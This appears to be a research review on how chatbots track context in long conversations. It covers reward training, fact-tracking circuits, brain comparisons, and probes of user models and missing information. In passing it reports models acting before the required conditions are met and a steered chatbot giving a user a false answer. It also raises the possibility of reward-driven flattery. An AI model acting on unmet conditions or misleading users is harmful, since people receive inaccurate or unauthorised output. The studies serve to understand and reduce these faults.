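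Wang and colleagues then changed the reward. They had another model remove one or two conditions from some problems, which made them unsolvable. A reply to one of these problems scored 1 if it asked a question, discussed the problem without answering it, gave several conditional answers or declined to answer, and 0 if it gave a definite answer. Complete problems kept the ordinary reward. They called this method ICPO and tested the models on school maths problems split into pieces.

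| Model | Starting chatbot | After ordinary RLVR | After ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

In the paper's figures, ICPO raised scores by an average of about 75% over the starting chatbots. Compared with ordinary RLVR, it raised them by 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one, but the paper describes the 75% as the gain over ordinary RLVR.

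Ordinary RLVR also improved the scores, even though it made the models more inclined to guess. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better maths. Their results therefore don't support the simple claim that RLVR makes models worse at conversations. A training stage can strengthen a bad habit and still improve the final answers if gains in another skill outweigh the harm.

ICPO's further gain is harder to explain by mathematical skill, because the two trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored almost the same on complete competition problems (37.8% and 38.2%). But some of the gain may have little to do with recognising incomplete questions. Ordinary reward training tends to narrow a model's range of replies. Another method, RL-PLUS, counteracts this without rewarding questions, and it reached 51.6%, more than halfway from ordinary RLVR's score to ICPO's. ICPO also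 gives a flat refusal the same reward as a question that would get the missing fact.

### What newer models keep and lose

A split instruction tests whether a model can combine a few fixed details, but longer conversations make other demands. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified six kinds of failure in a large chatbot's logs and built 209 tasks in Chinese around them, with conversations of 12 to 76 turns.

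In one task, a user mentions in passing the cat hair all over the sofa. More than forty turns later, after chat about skincare and television, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which can kill cats. In another, the price of a subscription changes several times before returning to its original value, and the model has to write the final price list. A third begins with formal rules for when a company may quarantine a batch of medicine. The user later reports only informal worries, such as an unsigned draft, and then asks for a list of quarantine actions. The model should record what is known and what is still pending instead of writing the list.

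The table shows the average share of the requirements, weighted by importance, that four of the 22 configurations met in tests run between May and July 2026.

| What the reply depends on | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact mentioned once in passing | 71.2% | 48.9% | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| Dozens of accumulated requirements | 86.2% | 79.5% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
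| The latest version of details that changed | 84.9% | 90.0% | 53.8% | 83.4% |
| Which objects fit a complicated description | 90.7% | 95.2% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| Whether the conditions for acting are met | 60.9% | 62.5% | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| What a word such as "it" refers to, many turns back | 69.0% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 49.9% |

These models were good at picking out objects from a list of attributes, and fairly good at following many explicit requirements. They were much less reliable with passing remarks and distant references. No configuration scored above 65% on waiting to act until the conditions were met. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 77.2%, but only 41.1% of its replies met every requirement. These figures overstate how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Ye and colleagues chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty.

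Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models at remembering a passing remark but among the worst at tracking values that changed. If using context were a single skill, its results on these two tasks wouldn't differ so much.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers reran three kinds of task, keeping the user's messages the same but changing the assistant's earlier replies. These replies were the model's own, GPT-5.5's, or left out. The results are averages for 17 configurations.

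| What the reply depends on | Model's own earlier replies | GPT-5.5's earlier replies | No earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact mentioned once in passing | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| The latest version of details that changed | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Whether the conditions for acting are met | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

When details changed, deleting the model's replies raised the score by almost 14 points. Its old summaries had kept outdated values in the conversation, where they competed with the user's corrections. Good replies helped with passing remarks. A strong assistant would turn the comment about cat hair into an explicit reminder to choose pet-safe plants, which made the fact easier to use forty turns later. Changing the replies had little effect on whether models acted too early. In those cases, the rules were usually stated plainly, and the models tended to produce the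 requested list anyway.

So Laban and colleagues' finding that models rely too heavily on their own answers still holds for some newer models, but it explains only one of these three weaknesses. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a related fault in leading models, which can act as if something the user mentioned earlier still applies when it no longer does.

Other recent results are milder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The drop may not come from losing track, because the judge didn't see the results of tools used for earlier requests and so couldn't always tell where reused information came from. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that search documents before answering. Some found the evidence they needed but failed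 to use it across turns, while at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

### Finding the misread turn

When a conversation has gone wrong, the mistake persists if the user carries on, but starting again loses everything the assistant got right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes finding the particular misreading and repairing only that.

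Suppose a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, a departure before 6 p.m. Several questions later it proposes a flight, and the user rejects it. The rejection shows that something is wrong but not which of the recorded requirements is to blame. The method, called Loci, considers each remaining flight in turn. If that flight were the one the user wanted, every recorded requirement that rules it out would be a mistake. Flights that conflict with fewer of the requirements usually get a higher probability. Each requirement then gets a score:

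probability that a requirement is wrong = total probability of the flights it rules out

If "before 6 p.m." rules out two flights with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, its score is 0.9. Loci deletes a requirement with a very high score, prompts the user to confirm one with a moderate score, and keeps the rest.

Morosini and colleagues first tested this on a guessing game in which they had planted the misreadings themselves. At the highest error rate, the requirement Loci ranked most suspect was wrong 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a simpler method designed for conversations with a single error. They then had Llama 3.1 8B play the game freely and make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative, depending on the subject. It averaged about 8 turns across the four subjects, compared with 42 for starting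 again.

Llama was also worse than Loci at finding its own misreadings. When the researchers used Loci's ranking instead of Llama's, recovery took 41% fewer turns. A model that misreads an answer may well misread it again when it checks.

The method needs a fixed list of everything the user might want, which most conversations don't provide, and Morosini and colleagues tested it on small models. Still, it recovered quickly and kept most of what the assistant had recorded. In these games, at least, a model could fail a conversation without having misunderstood all of it.

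### How much single-turn rewards explain

The ICPO experiment directly supports the idea that scoring each reply on its own encourages guessing, at least for maths problems. The same pressure might explain why models write a quarantine list before anyone has authorised it, since a filled-in table looks more helpful than a note about pending conditions. Ye and colleagues found that extra reasoning did little to correct this habit, which is consistent with a learned bias. But they didn't compare models before and after reward training, and supervised training on complete answers could teach the same habit.

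Scoring replies one at a time doesn't explain other errors. It doesn't reward recommending lilies to a cat owner or citing the latest documents more than the earlier ones, and a rater who had read the conversation would mark down a price list with an outdated price if they noticed it. These failures look more like limits on how well a model finds and combines information in a long text, though reward training may do too little to correct them.

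A bad reply does not establish that the network failed to represent the relevant fact. In one of the pet-safety conversations, Grok 4.5 took account of the cat and the danger from lilies, then recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats. It represented the fact but applied it incompletely. A reply with an outdated price is more ambiguous, because the network may never have registered the correction, or it may have represented both prices and written the wrong one.

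Deleting old replies or rewriting the request can show that a model is able to use a detail under better conditions, but not what the network contained when it gave the bad answer. Researchers have to examine the activations to find that out. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) has begun to do this with split instructions, looking for an internal signal that information is still missing.

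## Tracking facts in a text: what fine-tuning changes inside the network

A chatbot that puts an old price in a price list has failed to connect something in the text with the latest fact about it. To study how a network makes such connections, researchers use a much simpler task. A model reads "The apple is in box F, the key is in box B. Box F contains the" and has to supply the next word.

The contents of the boxes are random, so the network can't have learned where the apple is during pretraining. It has to record which object goes with which box as it reads. It does this mainly through its attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

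The task has to rule out a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz describe pairs of attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If the text had said "Box F contains the apple", these heads could finish the second sentence by repeating the first. Repetition fails here because the text names the object before the box, so the words after "box F" are about the key.

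### Finding the parts responsible

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used this word order with seven boxes, so picking an object at random would be right about 14% of the time. Llama-7B, a base model from Meta, was right 66% of the time.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers ran the model on a prompt and on a scrambled version with other objects, labels and questions. They then reran the original prompt, but replaced the signal along one connection between two components with the signal from the scrambled run. If the connection mattered, the correct answer became less likely:

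score = (probability after the swap − original probability) / original probability

If a swap lowers the probability of "apple" from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the score is −0.75. The researchers started at the model's output and worked backwards, keeping the connections with the most negative scores. This gave them 90 heads, which they cut to 72 by dropping those that contributed almost nothing. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average value, the model still got 66% of the answers right. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it got almost none right.

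A set of components that does a job together like this is called a circuit. This one has four groups of heads, which work roughly in sequence:

1. Heads at the first mention of box F gather information from the words around it.
2. Heads at the second mention of box F detect where the matching object is in the list.
3. Heads at the end of the prompt receive that position and pass it on.
4. Other heads at the end of the prompt use the position to find the object and copy it into the prediction.

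The job of the first group is the least certain, because the researchers inferred it from where those heads direct their attention.

Surprisingly, the middle groups of heads mostly carry a position, rather than the box's letter or the object. The evidence comes from copying activations from one prompt to another. In the first prompt, a book, a cup and a computer are in boxes A, B and C, and the model has to say what is in box C. In the second, a document, a pot and a cross are in boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about box X. Copying the middle heads' activations from the first run into the second should change the answer to "computer" if they carry the object, or to "cross", the third object in the second list, if they carry its position. "Cross" is not the right answer to either question. Such tests showed that about 70% of the heads in each middle group carried positions.

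### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then tested three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users shared online. Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic problems, Goat by adding a small set of weights and FLoat by changing the original ones.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
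| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

All three models were fine-tuned with supervised training and had no reward stage. Vicuna, the closest of the three to a chatbot, learned to imitate conversations, but this had no measurable effect on its ability to track facts. Its one-point gain is well within the margin of error for 500 test items. Training on arithmetic helped a good deal, even though arithmetic doesn't involve the boxes used in the test.

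The heads found in Llama-7B also accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' performance. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found larger circuits of about 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original heads. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt, then copied the outputs of some attention heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's performance to the fine-tuned model's level, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. Although fine-tuning can change how a network represents information, the two models' representations were still similar enough for Llama-7B to use the fine-tuned model's activations.

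Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The evidence for this is good, but the swap shows less precisely where the enhancement happened. The object-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their output reflects any earlier improvement. Copying the position also helped, so at least part of the gain probably arose before the final step.

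### Following what characters believe

Some of the same researchers later studied a harder kind of tracking in finished chatbots. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as Bob filling one with beer and Carla another with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. If the character couldn't have known, the right answer is "unknown".

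In the mechanism the researchers found, the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in order of appearance as it reads the story. It stores a copy of this marker alongside the drink. When the question arrives, the model brings another copy to the end of the prompt, and attention uses the match between the two copies to retrieve the drink.

The researchers tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct by copying activations from one story into another. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. When they copied the final token's activations from a layer after layer 56 into the original story, the model answered "tea", so those activations already encoded the drink itself. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. At that stage, the activations evidently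 held a marker for the first drink but not yet the drink itself.

A further step handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model creates a marker for who can see whom, and uses it to add what Carla did to the information it retrieves about Bob. This step is the most relevant to belief, because without it the task is close to remembering who filled which container and applying a rule for when to answer "unknown".

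The study covered three fine-tuned chatbots, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and its main experiments used only stories that the model got right. The results therefore show how the models succeed, but not how often they succeed or which stage of training produced this ability. However, Llama-7B, a base model, also finds an object by its place in the order, so pretraining can evidently produce at least a simple version of this kind of mechanism.

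### What happens when the contents change

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) uses a version of the box task in which the contents change, unlike the version described so far. The text first lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 changes, such as "Remove the car from Box 0" and "Put the plane into Box 0". The model has to give the final contents.

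FLoat's advantage nearly disappeared on boxes whose contents had changed at least once, where it scored 5.9% and Llama-7B scored 4.3%. Both did worse than a method that guessed from the objects mentioned with each box. On boxes that hadn't changed, where copying the first description is enough, FLoat scored 89.3% and Llama-7B 97.9%. The arithmetic training had improved the ability to look up an object in one kind of sentence, but this barely carried over to tracking changes in a box's contents.

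Further training on computer code helped more. It clearly improved the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the smallest Llama 2 and a Gemma model gained little. A program's variables change as it runs, so predicting code may give a network more practice at following changes than predicting ordinary prose does. This training used next-token prediction, with no human preferences or rewards.

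Kim and colleagues also tested what they call alignment tuning, which covers SFT, RLHF and DPO. Base models generally improved, and small ones improved most. Models that had already trained on code sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The best result on boxes whose contents had changed, 64.9%, came from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama that had both code training and alignment tuning.

These comparisons include preference-tuned models, but they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because models such as Llama 2-Chat had also undergone supervised fine-tuning. The chatbots also received the task as a conversation, while the base models received it as plain text. Kim and colleagues note that the mixture of tuning methods and data may explain why results differ between models.

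### What preference training changes inside

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a cleaner experiment on DPO. Andrew Lee and colleagues first located vectors in GPT-2 that made toxic words more likely, then used DPO to train the network on pairs of continuations in which the preferred one was not toxic. The training left these vectors almost unchanged, but small shifts across many layers kept the network's activations away from the regions that triggered them. When the researchers made a few of the vectors easier to trigger, the toxic output returned.

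The researchers compared the same model before and after DPO, which isolates the effect of the training. DPO changed when the network used a mechanism but left the mechanism itself in place. That kind of change could still help a model understand context, if the model learned to use an existing mechanism in the right situations. But avoiding toxic words is a fairly general habit, and GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

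*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Du and colleagues, looks at larger models and more kinds of information. It reports that post-training left factual knowledge stored in the same places but altered some of the representations. The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after, and researchers could use it to steer both versions of a model. The direction associated with refusing a request changed much more. This makes sense if a network already learns to keep track of what is true during pretraining, and developers mostly teach it to refuse later. But the paper compares base models with finished chatbots, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

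None of these studies traces a fact-tracking circuit in the same model before and after a reward stage. The OLMo-2 models that Yu and colleagues used to study implied meaning would suit this experiment because versions exist from before and after DPO. Researchers could find the box circuit in the SFT version, look for it in the DPO version, and swap activations between them. They would need to include boxes whose contents change, since FLoat's results show that the easier task can be misleading.

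### Does a tracking circuit amount to understanding?

One way to judge such a circuit is by the three kinds of connection that Beckmann and Queloz look for inside a network. They treat these as levels, each building on the one before. *Conceptual understanding* connects the many descriptions of a thing. *State-of-the-world understanding* covers the facts about that thing, which a network may also update as they change. *Principled understanding* covers the rule behind those facts.

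One example of a network keeping facts current is Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. One move can flip several discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour. Probes could nevertheless read the state of every square from the network's activations with nearly perfect accuracy. When researchers altered a disc in this internal record, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

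The example of principled understanding is a network trained on addition that wraps around at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle, which makes the wrapping automatic.

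One requirement that Beckmann and Queloz take from other philosophers is that an internal state must play a causal role in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The box circuit meets this requirement, because changing the position in the circuit changes the answer predictably. The circuit also connects an object with a fact about it that appears only in the prompt, so it does more than recall a fact from training.

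It doesn't clearly meet the standard that Othello-GPT sets. In the experiment that found the circuit, the contents of the boxes stay the same, and Llama-7B fails almost completely on tests where they change. The larger models in Kim and colleagues' tests must have some way to update their record of the contents, but nobody in that study looked for it inside the networks.

The case for principled understanding is weaker still. The box circuit works for apples, keys or any other object, but induction heads are just as general, and Beckmann and Queloz say that these fall short of grasping a principle that connects facts. The box circuit seems to fall short too. It finds the third object in a list without relying on what it means for a box to contain something, and it would presumably work much the same way if the sentences paired people with cities.

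By this account, the circuit is a limited form of state-of-the-world understanding, and the arithmetic training made it more reliable but did not turn it into a higher kind of understanding. If reliability is the standard, the rise from 66% to 82% is a larger gain, though only for boxes whose contents don't change.

The account also allows that a network may have a good mechanism and not use it. Towards the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few moves remain. Beckmann and Queloz think language models generally combine such shortcuts with more sophisticated mechanisms. If so, finding a tracking circuit in a chatbot wouldn't show that the circuit produced any particular reply.

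### Comparing models with the brain

Another approach tests whether models represent sentences as people's brains do. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. The sentences came in six sets that reused many of the same words. One set began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and included versions with the roles swapped, such as "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment."

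For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain's responses to the two sentences were, and how similar a model's representations of them were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A positive correlation means that pairs the model represents similarly also tend to produce similar brain responses. The table gives the average correlations in the brain's language regions for pairs within a set, where shared words are of little help.

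| How the sentence is represented | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 |

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did better than the method that ignored word order, but they still treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Even the best correlation was small, partly because brain scans are noisy.

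None of the five transformers in the study's average is a chatbot. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists them as ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI embedding model. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, typically so that a computer can search for similar texts. The full study covered eight transformers, including Llama 3, which also did poorly in most of its layers. But it didn't compare models before and after reward training, so it can't show what that training changes.

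The method could also miss information that a model has. Suppose a sentence's representation consists of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and only two of them encode who did what. Swapping the roles flips those two, but the usual measure of similarity, here the share of numbers that match minus the share that differ, would still be 0.96. A probe could nevertheless read the roles perfectly, and the network could use them. This could happen in a real model, because Prakash and colleagues found that the markers linking characters to drinks occupied only a small part of the activations. Fodor and colleagues stress that their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles.

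GPT-4's results support this caution. The researchers asked 502 other people to rate how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning, and asked GPT-4 to do the same. For pairs within a set, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method in the study. The five transformers averaged 0.661. GPT-4 also labelled which words named the agent, the thing affected and so on, and the method that used these labels best matched the brain. A chatbot whose training included RLHF could therefore identify who did what to whom, and take it into account when comparing sentences. Without a version of GPT-4 from before that training to compare, we can't tell whether rewards contributed.

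Another reason not to treat a poor match with the brain as a lack of understanding is that people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data for the same sentence pairs. This doesn't suggest that the raters failed to understand the sentences. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the raters were not the people scanned, and because they compared sentences instead of reading them one at a time.

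Other comparisons with the brain have had mixed results. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* found that the match between language models and brain activity depends mostly on the meanings of individual words, which fits Fodor and colleagues' results. By contrast, HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) describes research in which people listened to a 30-minute podcast, and their later brain responses matched the deeper layers of language models, where the models combine words with their context. Both findings could be right, because people listening to ordinary speech seldom need to tell apart two sentences that use the same words in different roles.

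A good match wouldn't settle the question either. ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17 language models solved pattern puzzles, such as finding the missing item in a sequence. The attention heads whose activity most resembled people's brain signals were not the ones that most affected the answer. Models could still solve the puzzles without the brain-like heads. Removing an eighth of the heads, chosen for their direct effect on the answer, lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing heads at random.

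## What models register about users and requests, and whether they use it

The box circuit retrieves facts that a text states. But a good reply also depends on much that goes unstated, such as the user's age, whether a request leaves out something essential, or whether carrying it out would hurt somebody. Researchers have looked for signs that finished chatbots register these things too, and have had mixed success in linking those signs to the chatbots' behavior.

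### Estimating who the user is

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show users what a chatbot had inferred about them and let them correct it. They worked with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat and looked for four attributes: age, gender, education and social class.

To train probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-chat to generate 13,900 of them, for example by asking for a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender. They then trained two kinds of linear probe. For "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For "control" probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's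 last message, just before the chatbot replies.

They also tested whether what each probe had found affects the reply. While the chatbot answered a question, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, they pushed its activations along the probe's direction, once towards "female" and once towards "male". GPT-4 then had to match each reply to its push. It would have been right about half the time if the pushes had no effect. They used 30 questions for each attribute.

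| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: successful pushes | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: successful pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate for every attribute, but the control probes were better at changing the replies. With 30 questions per attribute, most of the gaps in control are only two to four replies, but they all favor the control probes. This is probably because the unfinished sentence leads the network to infer the user's gender, while the end of an ordinary message contains whatever the network has prepared for its answer. So the position where an attribute is easiest to read may not be where it most affects the reply.

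When a user asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed its activations towards a low social class, it said there were no direct flights. The chatbot's estimate of the user can therefore affect its reply. Here it made the reply worse, since a considerate travel agent might mention the cheaper flights first but wouldn't deny that direct ones exist.

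But a strong intervention doesn't show how much the estimate matters in an ordinary conversation. Chen and colleagues altered ten layers of the network at once until the reply was complete. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to normal use. It studies small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap", and reports an internal signal whose size tracks how far such cues shift a model's recommendations. The signal also provides a direction that researchers can suppress to reduce the shift. Removing a signal the network produced itself gives better evidence that the network was relying on it than adding one from outside does.

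### How much the wording gives away

The probes' accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without two other numbers. One is a floor, the score that someone could get from simple features of the input without looking inside the network. The other is a ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the whole input. What matters is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

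share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg illustrates this with a small network that learned to combine the results of several scientific studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information to find. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the range between floor and ceiling that was recovered was 78% before the change and 82% after it, so the network was still extracting information about as well as before.

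Garg revisited the dashboard study and found that the wording of the conversations alone predicted users' attributes almost as well as the activations did, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. This isn't very surprising, since the instructions for writing the conversations asked for the user's gender to be apparent. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes picked up more than the raw text because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, but deeper layers might only make the same clues easier for a linear probe to read.

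None of this shows that the chatbot lacks a model of its user. A network gets all its information about a user from the text, so a good user model and a good word counter may well agree, and accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The case for a user model therefore depends mainly on the interventions, whose results word counting can't explain.

Accuracy was also lower with real people. In a trial with 19 participants, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. One man complained that the chatbot suggested dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. The probe had correctly read the chatbot's mistaken estimate of his gender, and the chatbot's advice fitted that estimate.

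### Reading the model's opinion instead of the facts

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from that distinction in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They study who the model takes the user to be, whether or not it is right. After a real conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and average its answers over different wordings and orderings of the options. They call these averaged answers the model's beliefs.

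They then look for the part of the activations that encodes the beliefs. Their method compresses the activations at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers and writes those numbers into a second copy of the model, which receives the question about the user but not the conversation. Training adjusts only the compressing and writing steps, until the second copy gives the same answers as the first would. Since the second copy has no other information about the user, the 128 numbers must contain the information required for those answers.

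Holmov and colleagues tested this on three fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the 128 numbers from one value of an attribute towards another changed 78% of the model's answers about that attribute. A push of the same size using the ordinary activations changed 21%, and a random one changed 13%. Part of this advantage comes from training, which had fitted the writing step to produce answers to just such questions. Pushing the 128 numbers also changed 37% of the answers about attributes that the researchers were trying to leave alone.

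Changing the model's estimate of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request. So the estimate affects how the model responds to requests, as well as its answers about the user.

The paper also gives a reason to distrust probes that learn from artificial examples. Probes trained on messages that announced the user's attributes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on new messages of that kind. On real conversations, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the model's own answers about the user, while probes using the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68. A probe can evidently learn to recognise a user's announcement without finding the estimate a model forms from hints.

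Neither study can show whether reward training created these user models, because both looked only at models that had already been fine-tuned. Pretraining could well have created them, since a teenager's message tends to continue differently from a pensioner's, and information about the writer therefore helps a network predict text.

Reward training might matter more for how a model uses its estimate of the user. If raters like replies that seem written for them, training should make the estimate affect the reply more, whether the result is a better-suited explanation or flattery based on the user's views. Refusal is a promising place to look for this effect because developers mostly teach it after pretraining. One of Holmov and colleagues' models, OLMo 3, has a public base version, so researchers could check whether the estimate of the user's intent is present before fine-tuning and whether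 it affects the base model's replies.

### Noticing that a question lacks information

A model that could detect when a request was incomplete could ask a question when it needed to. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Jerzy Kamiński and colleagues looked for a signal of this in six open chatbots with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used two datasets for each of three reasons a question may be unanswerable: it leaves out a quantity, the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, or nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?" They then trained probes on the models' activations at the end of the prompt.

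They measured success by the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random unanswerable question than to a random answerable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98 when tested on the same dataset they were trained on. Testing on a different dataset is harder because a probe can't rely on the quirks of the one it was trained on. Probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, and probes trained on one of the two passage datasets scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the other.

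Probes trained on one kind of missing information varied widely in how well they detected another. Between maths problems and one of the passage datasets, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and on which dataset the probe was trained on. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer often did little better than chance on the maths problems. But the researchers couldn't establish that the networks represent these two kinds of question separately, because the result changed with the layer and with how they controlled for wording.

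The probes were picking up more than vocabulary, at least on the maths problems. One dataset consists of pairs of nearly identical problems, where a small edit removes something the solver needs from one of them. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.24 on this dataset, worse than guessing. Across the maths and passage datasets, the probes beat the word counter by 0.44 to 0.72. Their success is hard to explain unless the networks register, in some form, that something is missing.

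### The same signal in a conversation

The researchers built 423 conversations similar to those in the split-instruction test to see whether the signal also works when a user supplies details gradually. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to calculate how much she raises. The conversation counts as incomplete until the user has supplied everything the model needs.

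Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. A score below 0.5 means that a probe tended to rate complete conversations as less complete than incomplete ones. When used to detect whether the model had enough information, these probes gave a positive result too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, typically by one or two turns.

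Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored 0.925 to 0.935, but a rule based only on how far through the conversation a turn came scored 0.934, because later turns are more likely to be complete. In a fairer test, which compared conversations at the same turn, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A classifier that counted the words in the user's messages, giving rarer words more weight, scored 0.79.

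This weakens the claim that the models keep track of whether they have enough information. To do so in the muffin problem, a model would have to work out that the answer depends on the trays, the muffins per tray, the price and the donation, and check which of these the user has mentioned. The word counter does neither, but it might learn, for instance, that programming tasks usually need more messages than maths problems, or that certain words tend to come with the last necessary detail. Since it does as well as the probes, their success can't be evidence that the network has worked out what the problem requires and checked what the user has supplied.

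The networks may still have registered whether a conversation was complete. A probe can succeed by using the same superficial cues as a word counter, even when there is a better signal elsewhere in the activations. To find out, researchers would need conversations that use nearly the same words but differ in whether they are complete, like the pairs of maths problems. They would also need to alter the signal and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to answer. Kamiński and colleagues planned such an experiment but didn't run it.

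### Asking when the signal appears

A signal that performs only as well as a word counter could still be useful. Kamiński and colleagues ran a probe on each conversation, and whenever it detected missing information, a fixed instruction made the chatbot ask one clarifying question. A simulated user answered with one of the facts not yet revealed. Of the turns the probe flagged, 74% to 88% were incomplete, compared with 54% to 58% of randomly chosen turns.

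The table shows how often the conversation ended with the right answer.

| When the model asks | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to itself | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| When the probe detects missing information | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Whenever information really is missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| At random turns, equally often | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
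| Left to itself, with the user's messages repeated at the end | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

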